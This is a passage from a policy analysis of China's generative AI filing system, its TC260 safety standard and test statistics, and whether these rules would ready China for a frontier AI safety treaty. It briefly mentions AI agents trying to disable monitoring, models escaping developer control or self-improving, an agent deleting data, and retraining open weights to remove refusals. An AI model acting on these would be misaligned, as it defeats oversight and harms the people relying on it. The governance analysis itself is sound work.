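Experts also disagree about whether the filing amounts to a licence. Bit Wise contrasts Angela Huyue Zhang, who reported lawyers' observation that many companies only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices, with Sheehan, who thought regulators treated registration more like a licence because they withheld acceptance until a model satisfied them. The Interim Measures partly support Zhang, since they do not call the filing a permit and mention administrative permits in a separate article. The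 Guangzhou guide and most of Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan's view of how the system works in practice. Officials can keep a service offline through repeated rounds of testing without formally rejecting it.

Apps built on someone else's filed model can use an easier route called registration. For example, a travel company whose chatbot sends each question to a filed model through an API registers the chatbot with the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and receives a listing number. The Guangzhou guide still requires documents and test accounts, but not a security assessment report. By 31 October 2026, 955 apps or features had taken this route and 1,245 services had completed the full filing, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Both kinds must display the model's name and their filing or listing number. Registration relies on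 the original filing having covered the risks of the new use, but a model that answered general questions acceptably may behave differently with a travel company's instructions and data.

### The standard behind the assessment

TC260 turned the broad duties into numerical requirements. The first version of these requirements, TC260-003, appeared in February 2024. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, published a translation titled *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The document requires companies that file to assess themselves against each provision and submit a report. If they do the assessment in-house, at least three responsible people must sign it, including the company's legal representative, though one person may sign in two roles.

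A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, succeeded it on 1 November 2025. The new standard appears in English in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The drafting organizations included DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, several universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. It is only a recommended standard, but its introduction lists support for filing, registration and testing among its purposes.

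The standard lists 31 risks in five groups:

- *Violations of core socialist values* (8 risks), including subversion, separatism, terrorism, obscenity and false information.
- *Discrimination* (9), for instance by ethnicity, belief, sex, age or health.
- *Commercial violations* (5), such as copyright infringement and disclosure of trade secrets.
- *Violations of other people's rights* (7), including defamation, invasion of privacy and danger to physical or mental health.
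- *Failures in sensitive services* (2), meaning seriously inaccurate or unhelpful answers in fields such as medicine and finance.

The list does not include biological weapons, cyber attacks or loss of control. An assessor might fit some cases under national security, terrorism or danger to health, but the standard does not require questions about them. It also omits TC260-003's general note on long-term risks.

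Testing starts with the training data. A company has to sample each data source before and after collecting from it, and it may not use a source in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". After that it filters all the data and samples the result. To test the finished model, it builds three banks of questions:

- at least 2,000 questions that test whether the model's answers contain any of the 31 risks
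- at least 500 questions that the model should refuse
- at least 500 questions that the model should answer

The last bank is included because a chatbot could most easily pass the other tests by refusing anything sensitive. Its questions must cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and revolutionary heroes, among other topics. A bank of 500 questions must include at least 20 on each topic. A chatbot that refused everything about China would therefore fail, though one that refused only the history questions could still pass. The company should update the first two banks at least once a month.

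| Test | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of all data of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
| Model's answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Model's answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
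| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

These figures match those in TC260-003, which included them all in its main requirements in 2024. In the current standard, only the 5% limit for data sources and the 90% rate for answers are in the main text. The rest, including the sample sizes for the model's answers, are in an appendix of reference methods. A provincial office may still expect companies to meet them, but a company could argue that another method is just as good. CSET also doubts how far regulators can enforce the stricter parts, given the fierce competition in China's AI industry and how quickly companies replace their models.

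Another weakness is that the company writes the questions for its own assessment. The standard suggests improving the model with a bank of risky test questions but has no rule to keep those questions out of the later assessment. A model could therefore score well because it was trained on similar questions. The officials' own tests provide some protection if they use different questions.

### What a pass establishes

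If a company draws 1,000 questions at random from its bank and has people check the model's answers, the model passes if at least 900 are acceptable. How much can the company learn from a pass about the model's real failure rate, the share of answers that would fail across an unlimited number of similar questions?

| Real failure rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 5% | Almost certain |
| 8% | About 99% |
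| 10% | About 53% |
| 12% | About 3% |
| 15% | Less than 1 in 10,000 |

The test is good at catching common faults. A model that gives unacceptable answers to 15% of such questions has almost no chance of passing. If a model passes with exactly 100 failures, the most allowed, the company can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 12%. Because the questions are meant to probe for risks, a model that fails 10% of them probably fails far less often in ordinary use.

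The pass mark applies to all the risks together. The standard asks for at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks in the first two groups. If a bank of 2,000 questions has exactly 50 on separatism, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them. A model could fail all 25, answer everything else acceptably and score 97.5%. It could fail every question on three such risks and still pass with about 92.5%. Every failure also counts the same, whether the answer defames a celebrity or helps someone hurt people.

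For rare failures, even a perfect score says little. Let *p* be the real failure rate. The chance that one answer is acceptable is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* independent answers are all acceptable is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate still compatible with a perfect score at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

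*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, if the company asks 1,000 questions and sees no failures, it can be 95% confident that the real failure rate is below about 0.3%, or 3 in 1,000. That would be an excellent result if a failure meant an offensive remark. But if a million people each asked the chatbot one similar question, it could still give up to about 3,000 bad answers at that rate. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the company would need about three million questions without a failure.

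Deliberate misuse makes the problem worse because an attacker does not stop after one question. If the model gives dangerous help in 0.3% of cases and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 1,000 wordings has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers also learn from their failures and can share a wording that works.

The limit is even weaker for a single type of failure, because only the questions on that type count. If 10 of the 1,000 questions concern one risk and the model answers all 10 acceptably, its real failure rate on that risk could be as high as 26%. (The rule of three gives 30% because it is less accurate for small samples.) If the bank has no questions about biological weapons, a perfect score sets no limit on how often the model would help someone build one.

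## The case that China's rules make it readier to commit

The optimistic view of China's rules starts from the idea that the government could reuse much of its existing system to carry out a treaty, so it would have less to build first. For example, TC260 could add biological weapons to the list of risks in its standard and leave the rest of the generative AI filing as it is. The CAC would still withhold a filing number until the results satisfied it.

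The main argument comes from Sheehan, who separates the content of China's rules from the tools they rely on, such as disclosure forms, model audits and performance standards. A government can use the same tools to censor speech or to check automated decisions. He thought the registry was worth having even if officials learned little from the first version, because a ministry can write it into each new rule and change the questions on the form. In his 2024 study, he wrote that the registry had become a cornerstone of Chinese AI governance. He also expected officials to improve with practice, because awkward early meetings with companies exposed gaps in their knowledge and pushed them to train or hire people with the expertise they lacked.

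Sheehan was writing about domestic law. Carr (2026), in *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI*, makes a similar point about global agreements. She was responding to Dario Amodei, chief executive of the US developer Anthropic, who had proposed a plan for slowing frontier AI development. The plan starts with independent evaluators inside AI companies, followed by regulation and coordination among democracies, and then global agreements that include China. Carr objects that this treats China as the difficult last participant in a system that others have yet to create, although China already has assessments, filings, technical standards and government oversight. She accepts that these differ from Amodei's evaluators but thinks they perform some of the same functions. Her case is weaker on the most dangerous capabilities, because the Chinese document she cites for them, the AI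 Safety Governance Framework, is not binding.

Specialists in China make narrower claims that also support this case. *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based AI safety organization Concordia AI, reported in September 2026 that China's AI regulator had drawn attention to loss of control and to AI's biological risks. An earlier issue said that new guidelines on AI emergencies laid procedural and institutional foundations, though they mentioned frontier risks only briefly. In a talk titled *AI Policy in China*, Kwan Yee Ng pointed out that China often tries policies locally before adopting them nationally. She had found six provincial-level jurisdictions with policies on large models or artificial general intelligence. These policies mainly promoted development but also had provisions on safety testing.

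Experts went furthest in a report for the World Internet Conference, an organization close to the CAC, by proposing international emergency protocols for catastrophic risks. These could include suspending dangerous experiments and halting model deployment. AI Safety in China said the report might influence the CAC, but noted that the official accounts of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI.

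### From domestic rules to treaty duties

Together, these claims support an argument in four steps:

1. *The state knows who the developers are.* The algorithm registry and the generative AI filing identify most companies that offer AI to the Chinese public.
2. *Developers already accept tests before release.* Tests for dangerous capabilities would lengthen a procedure that companies know.
3. *The regulator can stop a service.* The CAC can withhold a filing number or suspend a service later. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the filing system as the main clearance mechanism for generative AI services.
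4. *Agencies can add duties without waiting for the legislature.* A draft rule on AI companions and similar services appeared in December 2025. The CAC and four other agencies issued the final version on 10 April 2026, and it was due to take effect on 15 July, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

If all this is right, China could carry out much of a treaty by extending duties that its companies and officials already know. A country without such duties would first have to set up an agency, give it legal powers and work out procedures.

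The argument is weaker for unreleased models. Companies accept tests of services they offer to the public, but they might react differently to tests of a model they use only in their own research. Departmental rules also need a basis in higher law, and while the CAC has clear authority over public chatbots, its authority over an unreleased model in a company's data centre is much less certain.

Legal scholars at Nanjing University have proposed a possible remedy, according to AI Safety in China. Their short AI law would set out principles and leave the specifics to later regulations. If the principles covered the development of dangerous models, agencies could then write departmental rules on training and internal use. AI Safety in China also reports that other leading scholars have raised extreme risks in their own proposals, though all of these are only academic drafts.

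### The contrast with voluntary US commitments

The United States relies on companies' consent in several areas where China compels them to comply. An executive order of 2 June 2026 encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before release, so it can run classified tests of the models' hacking abilities. Asia Society notes that companies can decline. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has more expertise in testing frontier models than any other part of the US government, also depends on voluntary agreements with developers and cannot block a release.

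More voluntary measures followed in September. On the 9th, in a letter published by ARI (2026), a US advocacy group, a coalition urged President Trump to release the confidential voluntary framework that supports the June order. On the 29th, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments described in *What's In A Name?* (2026) by the law firm Arnold & Porter. Six companies have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

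A treaty that required tests before release would therefore change the legal position of US companies more than that of Chinese ones, which their government can already compel to submit to tests. But China seems to have less experience than the United States with the most sensitive tests. US nuclear security officials and national laboratories have assessed Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024. Asia Society doubts that China's technical institutes have the links with security agencies that they would need for similar work.

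### A treaty with four duties

The hypothetical treaty described earlier dealt with one danger at the moment of release. A more ambitious treaty would also cover training, internal use and accidents, and might impose the four duties in the table below. The difficulty ratings reflect only law and administration, not political will.

| Duty | Chinese powers that could serve | What China would have to add | Difficulty |
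|---|---|---|---|
| Report training runs above a compute threshold | Algorithm registry; state oversight of computing infrastructure | A duty that applies during training, and checks on the reported figures | Moderate |
| Test models for dangerous capabilities before any use | Generative AI filing | New tests, coverage of internal use, and an agency able to judge the results | High |
| Report serious incidents | Duties to report illegal content; guidelines on AI emergencies | A definition of a serious incident, a duty on developers, and a channel to other countries | Low at home, moderate abroad |
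| Admit outside inspectors | Domestic inspection powers | A law admitting foreign inspectors, and rules to protect secrets | Very high |

**Training runs.** Compute here means the total number of calculations used to train a model. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ operations. For most language models, a common estimate is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text the model learns from. A developer that trained a model with 500 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens would use about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and have to report it. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count. The CAC could collect both figures by adding two fields to the registry form.

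Checking them would take more work, but officials could compare them with the hardware:

operations = number of chips × operations per second × share of that speed achieved × seconds

A cluster of 20,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second and running at 40% of that speed, would reach the threshold in about 145 days. A data centre's records of chips and dates would therefore reveal a report that was false by a wide margin, at least if the developer had not split the run between several sites. The CAC would need help from other agencies, since the state planning agency and the industry ministry are mainly responsible for computing infrastructure, according to Asia Society.

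The harder changes concern timing and scope. Registration comes only after a public launch, so the CAC would need a legal basis for a duty that began earlier and covered unreleased models. The new article on AI in the Cybersecurity Law might provide one, but AI Safety in China found that it introduced no new legal requirements, so a rule on training would depend on a broad interpretation of the article. A form designed for internet companies would also probably not reach military developers, since Asia Society describes the armed forces as operating through their own channel.

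A commitment to test models before any use could build on the generative AI filing, which already gives officials access to models before release. China also has researchers who could help write new tests. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted almost 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier AI safety over the previous six months, including work on the misuse of models in biology and chemistry. More recently, a major state-backed testing institution added frontier risks to its safety benchmark, according to AI Safety in China.

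China has not yet combined these tests with the power to stop a model. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the industry ministry's think tank, runs safety evaluations that companies can register for. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes the academy's plan to test models in June and July, then issue certificates and publish results. This gives the testers useful practice, but a company with a worrying model could choose not to register. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the authorities have begun building another benchmark, covering concerns such as data leaks and invented facts. Asia Society concludes that no Chinese body both specializes in frontier risks and has authority across all the fields they affect.

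A duty to test before *any* use would be harder still. The exemption for internal research is in a departmental rule, so the agencies that wrote it could narrow it if they had a basis in higher law. They would then have to decide which models to test. A developer may save many versions of a model during training and use some of them to write code or generate data for the next one. Requiring officials to clear every version would slow research badly, but testing only the last one could leave a dangerous version in use for months before anyone examined it. A workable rule might require a test whenever training passed a set amount of compute or the model improved sharply on a standard set of tasks, but someone would have to set those thresholds and revise them often.

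Reporting serious incidents would be the easiest duty to introduce domestically. Companies already keep logs and report illegal content, and TC260's emergency guidelines give them a starting point for grading and responding to incidents. The new rule would have to cover events that no user sees, such as the theft of a model or an attempt by an AI agent to disable its monitoring. It would also have to cover near misses, since they may be the only warning other laboratories get.

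Reporting incidents to other governments would be more delicate, because states are most likely to keep the most serious ones secret. But Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that in September 2026 the two countries agreed to continue talks on AI safety and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. The proposal falls far short of a binding duty to report, but it suggests that both governments see some value in receiving such warnings, and they can hardly expect to receive them without sending any.

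**Outside inspectors.** Chinese companies must already give Chinese inspectors technical and data support. The simplest arrangement would build on this power by having Chinese officials conduct the inspection while foreign experts watch, choose some of the test questions and see the results. China would need a new law, exceptions to its rules on trade secrets, and a way to stop foreign experts from learning how to copy a model while they check its safety.

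According to Asia Society, some Chinese researchers have argued that nobody can properly assess a system's safety without access to it. People in Washington can easily hear this as pressure for access to sensitive US technology. Beijing would have the same worry about American inspectors in a Chinese data centre, even with more practice at domestic inspection.

### Whether capacity makes agreement more likely

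A government can be able to carry out a treaty and still refuse to sign it, and nothing in the filing system shows that China is willing to sign. McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* argued before a summit between Trump and Xi that Beijing would not negotiate in good faith on AI safety. It recommended a narrow dialogue combined with maximum pressure through export controls.

The Chinese response to Amodei's plan was also cool. On 14 September, a Foreign Ministry spokesman warned that fearmongering and confrontation would hamper global AI governance (Lim, 2026, *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*). An analyst quoted in The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) thought China "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by US companies. Both reactions concern a plan that came from an American company and divided the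 world into democracies and their rivals, so they don't show that China would reject a treaty it had helped to write.

Supporters of the optimistic view can reply that capacity lowers the cost of agreeing. Let *B* be the value to China of the restraint that other countries would accept. Let *C* be the cost of carrying out its own duties, and *S* the strategic cost, such as slower progress or exposed secrets. China gains from joining if:

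*B* > *C* + *S*

Better regulation at home reduces *C*. It also reduces the risk that a Chinese company breaks the treaty without the government's knowledge and leaves China to take the blame. A lower *C* can change a close decision, but not one where the strategic reasons to refuse, *S*, outweigh *B*. Suppose *B* is 10 and *S* is 5, in arbitrary units. If *C* falls from 7 to 3, joining becomes worthwhile. But if *S* is 12, China should stay out even if *C* is zero.

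There is a little evidence that potential downsides affect Beijing's choices. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a speaker who worked on the issue under President Biden recalls that China at first showed no interest in discussing AI safety with the United States, but changed its approach after realizing that the world expected the two countries to lead and seeing little downside. But talks require little of a government, and one that accepts them may still balk at reporting its largest training runs. Prestige may not be enough to overcome that reluctance, since Sheehan found that China's regulators regarded global leadership in AI governance as a small bonus, not a major reason for their rules.

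Capacity matters more once leaders have decided to cooperate. The first official US–China dialogue on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, relied on diplomats and security generalists. It did not survive the change of US administration, which Asia Society attributes mainly to a lack of institutions with both technical knowledge and authority over frontier models. Asia Society thinks both countries still lack them. This matters in practice again because Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to set up a new intergovernmental dialogue (AI Safety in China, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*). China's Foreign Ministry can negotiate, but it cannot direct the regulators, planners and security agencies that would have to carry out an agreement.

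Domestic regulation might also change what leaders want by giving them new information. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, holds a position in the Party commission that oversees the CAC, so Asia Society expects the CAC's warnings about AI to reach the top leadership quickly. If officials began testing whether models can help with biological weapons, they could send alarming results up the same route, and leaders might raise their estimate of *B*. For now, the CAC's tests are much more likely to produce warnings about political content.

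Capable regulators also complicate the optimists' case, because they let a state reduce many risks alone. It could test its own models and punish careless companies without ever admitting a foreign inspector. But no Chinese regulator can stop an American laboratory from losing control of a model. If China's leaders came to fear that as much as an accident at home, they would still have a reason to want a treaty, even with good domestic rules.

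## The case that the rules are about content control, not frontier safety

Many specialists doubt that China's filing system is the kind of safety regulation a frontier treaty would need. They accept that the CAC can delay a chatbot's release until it passes a test, but argue that the test mostly checks whether the chatbot says things the Party forbids, and that a government can become very good at such testing without learning anything about biological weapons or loss of control.

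Alex Colville puts the case most strongly in China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025). He was answering Western writers who thought Chinese and foreign ideas of AI safety were converging, partly because 17 Chinese companies had signed a pledge in December 2024 to test models for safety. Colville points out that ten of the 17 also contributed to the national standard behind the generative AI filing. That standard lists breaches of "core socialist values" first among its risks. He thinks it is a better guide than the pledge to what the companies mean by safety.

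He also examined a set of sample questions that one of the standard's drafting bodies helped write. The questions treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power and academic research as a possible form of terrorism or extremism. But the set is a commercial supplement, not part of the standard. Although political content comes first in the standard, 23 of its 31 risks fall outside the core values group, and some of those, such as bad medical advice, would worry any regulator.

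Few experts dispute that the rules were not written for frontier risks, but they disagree about what this means for a treaty. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, who had cited the pledge as evidence of convergence, notes in The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules* that California requires companies to plan for loss of control and mass deaths, while China's rules focus more on information control and data protection. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, want regulators to build on the existing rules but also find that they mainly address content and security harms.

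### Strict about speech, lenient towards industry

In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang (2024) attributes the form of the rules to a "bifurcated approach", in which officials control what AI tells the public but encourage companies to press ahead with almost everything else.

Her explanation starts with the state's own interests. AI could weaken the Party's hold on public debate, so the CAC watches that risk closely. But the state also invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, which makes it reluctant to burden them. US chip controls and the economic slump that began in early 2023 gave it more reasons to regulate them lightly. Job losses, discrimination and breaches of privacy had not yet become serious threats to political stability, so officials were under little pressure to deal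 with them.

Zhang also thinks Chinese laws matter as signals. Officials and courts have wide discretion, so companies study each new law for hints about how strictly the state will enforce it. For example, the 2017 draft of the E-Commerce Law had eight detailed provisions on protecting data, but legislators dropped most of them after technology companies lobbied. Investors could see from this that the government wanted the industry to grow. Zhang interprets the concessions in the Interim Measures the same way and concludes that the measures have "little protective value" for the public.

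She fears that the government will act only after an accident, when the damage is hard to reverse, as she thinks it did with Covid-19 and the 2021 energy crisis. She also cites a January 2024 count by the head of Baidu of 238 large language models in China, only about 40 of which had regulatory approval. That gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the other models may have been waiting for approval or never meant for the public.

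Other writers see less leniency. ChinaTalk's *AI in Chains* argues that content controls could make models perform worse and that providers' duties could be too burdensome. More recently, ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs* described large companies pushing back against the 2026 rules on AI companions, which suggests that the companies consider the rules a burden. Zhang may also have described an unusually lenient period. Singer and Sheehan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), divide Chinese AI policy since 2017 into four eras and place the loosening between late 2022 and early 2025.

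Still, the priority Zhang identified remains. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) lists promoting AI innovation first among its aims. In November 2026 an official of the state planning agency promised companies transition periods and regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials under looser rules), the news site 凤凰网 reported in *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026). The same official said developers should disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, so the plan doesn't only loosen rules.

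Zhang argues that international rules can fill the gap where domestic ones are weak, and she wants the United States to cooperate more with China. Her argument gives other countries a good reason to want China in a treaty but only a weak reason to expect it to join, because a state that spares its companies strict rules at home for the sake of growth has the same motive to spare them international ones.

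### Does a dangerous model escape if the public never uses it?

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) finds that China classifies AI risk mainly by a system's capacity to shape political discourse. Developers therefore don't have to file a model under the Interim Measures if only their own engineers use it, however dangerous it is. The State Council's 2024 regulations on network data might apply to the data involved, but *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) notes that they don't classify or approve AI models themselves.

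California's Senate Bill 53, by contrast, applies based on the kind of company and model, regardless of what the public sees. As James Zhang and colleagues describe it, the law requires large frontier developers to publish and follow plans for managing catastrophic risks, including a model's escape from its developer's control.

The gap in China is narrower in practice than on paper. Its leading developers run public chatbots, so officials eventually test a version of much of what those developers build. But officials can miss the period before release and any model the developer keeps for itself. Those omissions could be acceptable only under a treaty limited to public releases.

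Sources disagree about whether China's rules cover AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of just answering questions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) finds that the Chinese regime covers AI output more completely than any other but does not cover agents at all. *Boiling the Frog* (2026) points out that agents overlap with generative AI services, which need a security assessment before public release. The second reading seems closer to the text of the rules, since an agent that writes messages for the public is generating content. But the assessment would be better suited to evaluating the agent's writing than its actions.

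### Do the tests measure what a model can do?

The filing standard leaves out biological weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control, although its drafters had considered such risks. James Zhang and colleagues point out that the February 2024 version had a note on long-term risks, which mentioned AI that copies itself, writes malware or makes biological or chemical weapons. TC260 may have dropped the note because it thought a general warning had no place in a standard that companies assess themselves against, but this removed the only mention of these dangers.

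Adding questions about weapons would solve only part of the problem, because content tests and capability tests work differently. In a content test, the assessor asks a question and decides whether the answer is acceptable. A refusal usually counts as a pass. In a capability test, the assessor tries to get the model's best performance, often by giving it tools and many attempts. An uplift study goes further and measures how much the model helps people:

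uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it

Suppose 10 out of 100 untrained volunteers can plan a difficult laboratory procedure with ordinary internet searches, and 35 out of another 100 can do so with a model's help, an uplift of 25 percentage points. The same model might score perfectly on a content test because it refused every direct question about weapons, even though the volunteers got what they needed by asking dozens of innocent-looking questions.

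Chinese institutions can do some frontier safety testing. In November 2025 the industry ministry's think tank published an evaluation of 15 code-generating models from three Chinese developers and rated two of them high risk. The think tank was concerned, among other things, about how often people without expertise could obtain complete attack code. But the filing standard doesn't require this kind of test.

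Companies have done little to fill the gap voluntarily, at least in public. A survey by Concordia AI, cited by James Zhang and colleagues, found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. Miles Kodama, one of Zhang's co-authors, writes in *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* that DeepSeek released the weights of its V3.2 model, the numbers needed to run it, without documenting any safety tests. An anonymous source has said that DeepSeek tests for dangerous capabilities privately. Kodama thinks there is less than a one in five chance that it does so to the best current standard.

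### Can a content regulator learn frontier safety?

The CAC's history gives sceptics good reason to doubt that its AI rules are aimed at frontier safety. Angela Zhang counts more than 30 Chinese regulations on online content since 2011 and traces the security assessment for AI back to a 2017 rule on news services. Each new rule was based on the last, so the agency ended up assessing chatbots with a procedure designed for news apps.

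Incentives probably matter as much as habit. An official with limited time has an obvious reason to check whether a chatbot insults Xi Jinping before checking whether it could help design a virus. Screenshots of an insult can spread within hours, and somebody will have to explain how the chatbot passed review, whereas missing the virus risk may have no consequences for years.

According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, most of the specialist knowledge is elsewhere, in bodies such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the industry ministry's think tank and Tsinghua University. The Shanghai laboratory has tested models for frontier risks using software from Britain's AI safety institute. These bodies belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the British and American institutes. Later that year the association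 had no dedicated staff or budget and worked mainly as a channel for talking to foreigners.

But the CAC's interests have spread beyond speech. Its 2026 rules on AI companions treat emotional dependence as a risk in its own right, according to *Regulation of AI*. It also guided work on version 3.0 of the framework, in which TC260 drew attention to automated cyber attacks and AI that improves itself beyond human control. Other parts of the state have relevant skills too. When the AI agent OpenClaw became popular in early 2026, the national computer emergency team warned that the agent could misunderstand an instruction and delete important data. Regulators quickly restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies.

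The CAC's administrative skills would carry over to frontier safety better than its scientific ones. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) suggests that Chinese authorities are more used to monitoring large numbers of organizations than their American or European counterparts. That would help if many companies could build dangerous models. The CAC could keep running the filing process while specialists judged the results, as long as the specialists could overrule an official who cared only about political content.

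### Could content control obstruct a treaty?

The argument so far is that content rules give China little of what a treaty needs. A stronger version is that they make China less willing to join one. This version relies mostly on an inference, though a reasonable one, from how the filing works.

To check whether a model's safeguards against biological misuse work, a foreign inspector would want the access Chinese officials already get, including the blocked keywords and test accounts with and without the company's moderation. By comparing the two kinds of account, the inspector could also learn what the company suppresses for political reasons. Checking the training data to confirm that the developer had removed dangerous virology might also show which history books it had removed. Usage logs link people's questions to their real names.

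China's leaders would have reasons to keep this secret. A keyword list shows what they fear and helps users get around the controls. Foreign inspection could also look like foreign supervision of Chinese censorship, which would conflict with Beijing's doctrine of cyber sovereignty, the principle that each state governs its own internet. An industry analyst quoted by The News International calls AI itself a "core sovereignty capability" for China, but that is an outsider's description, and it would apply even to a treaty that had no bearing on speech.

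The secrecy is also far from complete. Anyone can read the standard, and outsiders can question Chinese models. China Media Project asked three of them about programmes to preserve Uyghur culture, and two replied with official statements and no useful information. An inspector would learn more from the keyword lists, but outsiders already know that the censorship exists.

A dispute over definitions could be harder to avoid. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists harmful manipulation of human behaviour among its four main risks, alongside weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control. Colville cites a definition of catastrophic AI risk that includes authoritarian governments using AI to shape public opinion. If other countries wrote that definition into a treaty, they would be asking China to classify one of its own policies as a catastrophic risk.

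### Keeping content out of the treaty

The simplest answer is to limit the treaty to weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control, leaving out speech. How much protection China would then need depends on what the treaty requires.

| Duty | What it might reveal about censorship | Possible protection |
|---|---|---|
| Report large training runs | Almost nothing | None needed |
| Report serious incidents | Which political events officials treat as emergencies | A definition that excludes content |
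| Test for dangerous capabilities | Filters and rules for refusing questions | Chinese testers use agreed questions and share only the results |
| Admit outside inspectors | Keyword lists, data filters and users' records | Inspectors see the model and its test results, but not the rest of the filing or the logs |

If an agreement protected China's political secrets by letting it withhold any document it called a matter of content policy, China could use the same exemption to hide a breach. The parties might let a small team of agreed experts inspect disputed documents inside China, but that is close to the access Beijing would want to prevent.

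The recent US–China talks on AI risks and incident alerts suggest that content control need not block more modest cooperation. The planning official who spoke in November also urged countries to coordinate how they disclose vulnerabilities and respond to risks, 凤凰网 reports. None of this required China to open its censorship to outsiders, but it also didn't involve inspection, the hardest duty, which remains untried.

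### Using the same tools for other dangers

Censorship has also given Chinese companies practice in controlling what models do. To make a chatbot avoid a subject, developers can write examples of risky requests with acceptable replies, train the model on them, add a filter and test it with new questions. They could follow the same steps for requests about pathogens. Kodama argues that a state that can make companies test for 31 content risks could certainly make them evaluate biological risks.

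James Zhang and colleagues propose two changes to the filing. The documents would have to include a frontier safety policy, which sets out the capabilities that would make a model dangerous and what the company will do if its model reaches them. The tests would include evaluations for catastrophic risk, perhaps using the Shanghai laboratory's set. Even with these changes, refusal training would help mainly against people who misuse a hosted chatbot. It does little about a model that is stolen or has public weights, because anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing.

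China has often extended its AI rules. *Boiling the Frog* reports that the country's standards body has announced a mandatory security standard for AI agents. Zhang Linghan, a Chinese legal scholar, defends this step-by-step approach in *Progressive AI regulation* (2026). In her account, regulators step in when a technology begins to cause tangible social concern.

That method suits dangers that start small. Officials saw from OpenClaw what a badly controlled agent could do before one caused a disaster, and they had time to respond. Regulators may get no such warning from a model that can help someone make a pathogen, so they would have to start testing for that ability before it harmed anyone.

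## The case that rivalry and leaders' interests decide what China signs

Optimists and sceptics about China's AI rules both use those rules to predict what China would accept from other countries. A third group of writers hardly considers the rules. These writers think China's leaders sign an agreement when they see a strategic gain in it and refuse when it might hold the country back. In their view, officials can write any regulations the agreement requires afterwards.

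Chinese ministries have taken AI rules from published draft to signature in three to ten months, which supports the last point. Leaders who wanted a treaty could get most of the rules it would require fairly quickly, though training experienced testers would take longer.

### Two kinds of interest

The fullest case comes from McGuire, who led US policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden. He puts China about eight months behind the United States in AI, and thinks its leaders worry more about falling further behind than about a terrorist using a dangerous model. He argues that they therefore see safety talks as a chance to get technology, above all through relief from US export controls on advanced chips. He expects them to reject any agreement that limits their ability to catch up, and thinks they would probably break one if they signed it. His article does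 not mention China's domestic AI rules.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) similarly concludes that either power will be wary of binding limits if it thinks it is in a race, because the limits might restrain it more than its rival. The article interprets China's position paper on global AI governance as ruling out enforceable caps on the country's progress.

*China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) describes China as pursuing a different interest through a campaign to rewrite the world's AI norms with the support of developing countries. The two interests can conflict, because catching up with the United States is a reason to avoid limits, while winning a following is a reason to propose and sign agreements.

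That flexibility is also a weakness. If prestige explains every signature and rivalry explains every refusal, no behaviour could count against the theory. To be testable, it has to rule something out. Any of the following would be evidence against it:

- China accepts a costly limit on its own developers and gets no technology in return.
- China turns down an agreement that its leaders want, because no Chinese agency could carry it out.
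- China's diplomatic positions change after its domestic rules change, while its relations with the United States stay much the same.
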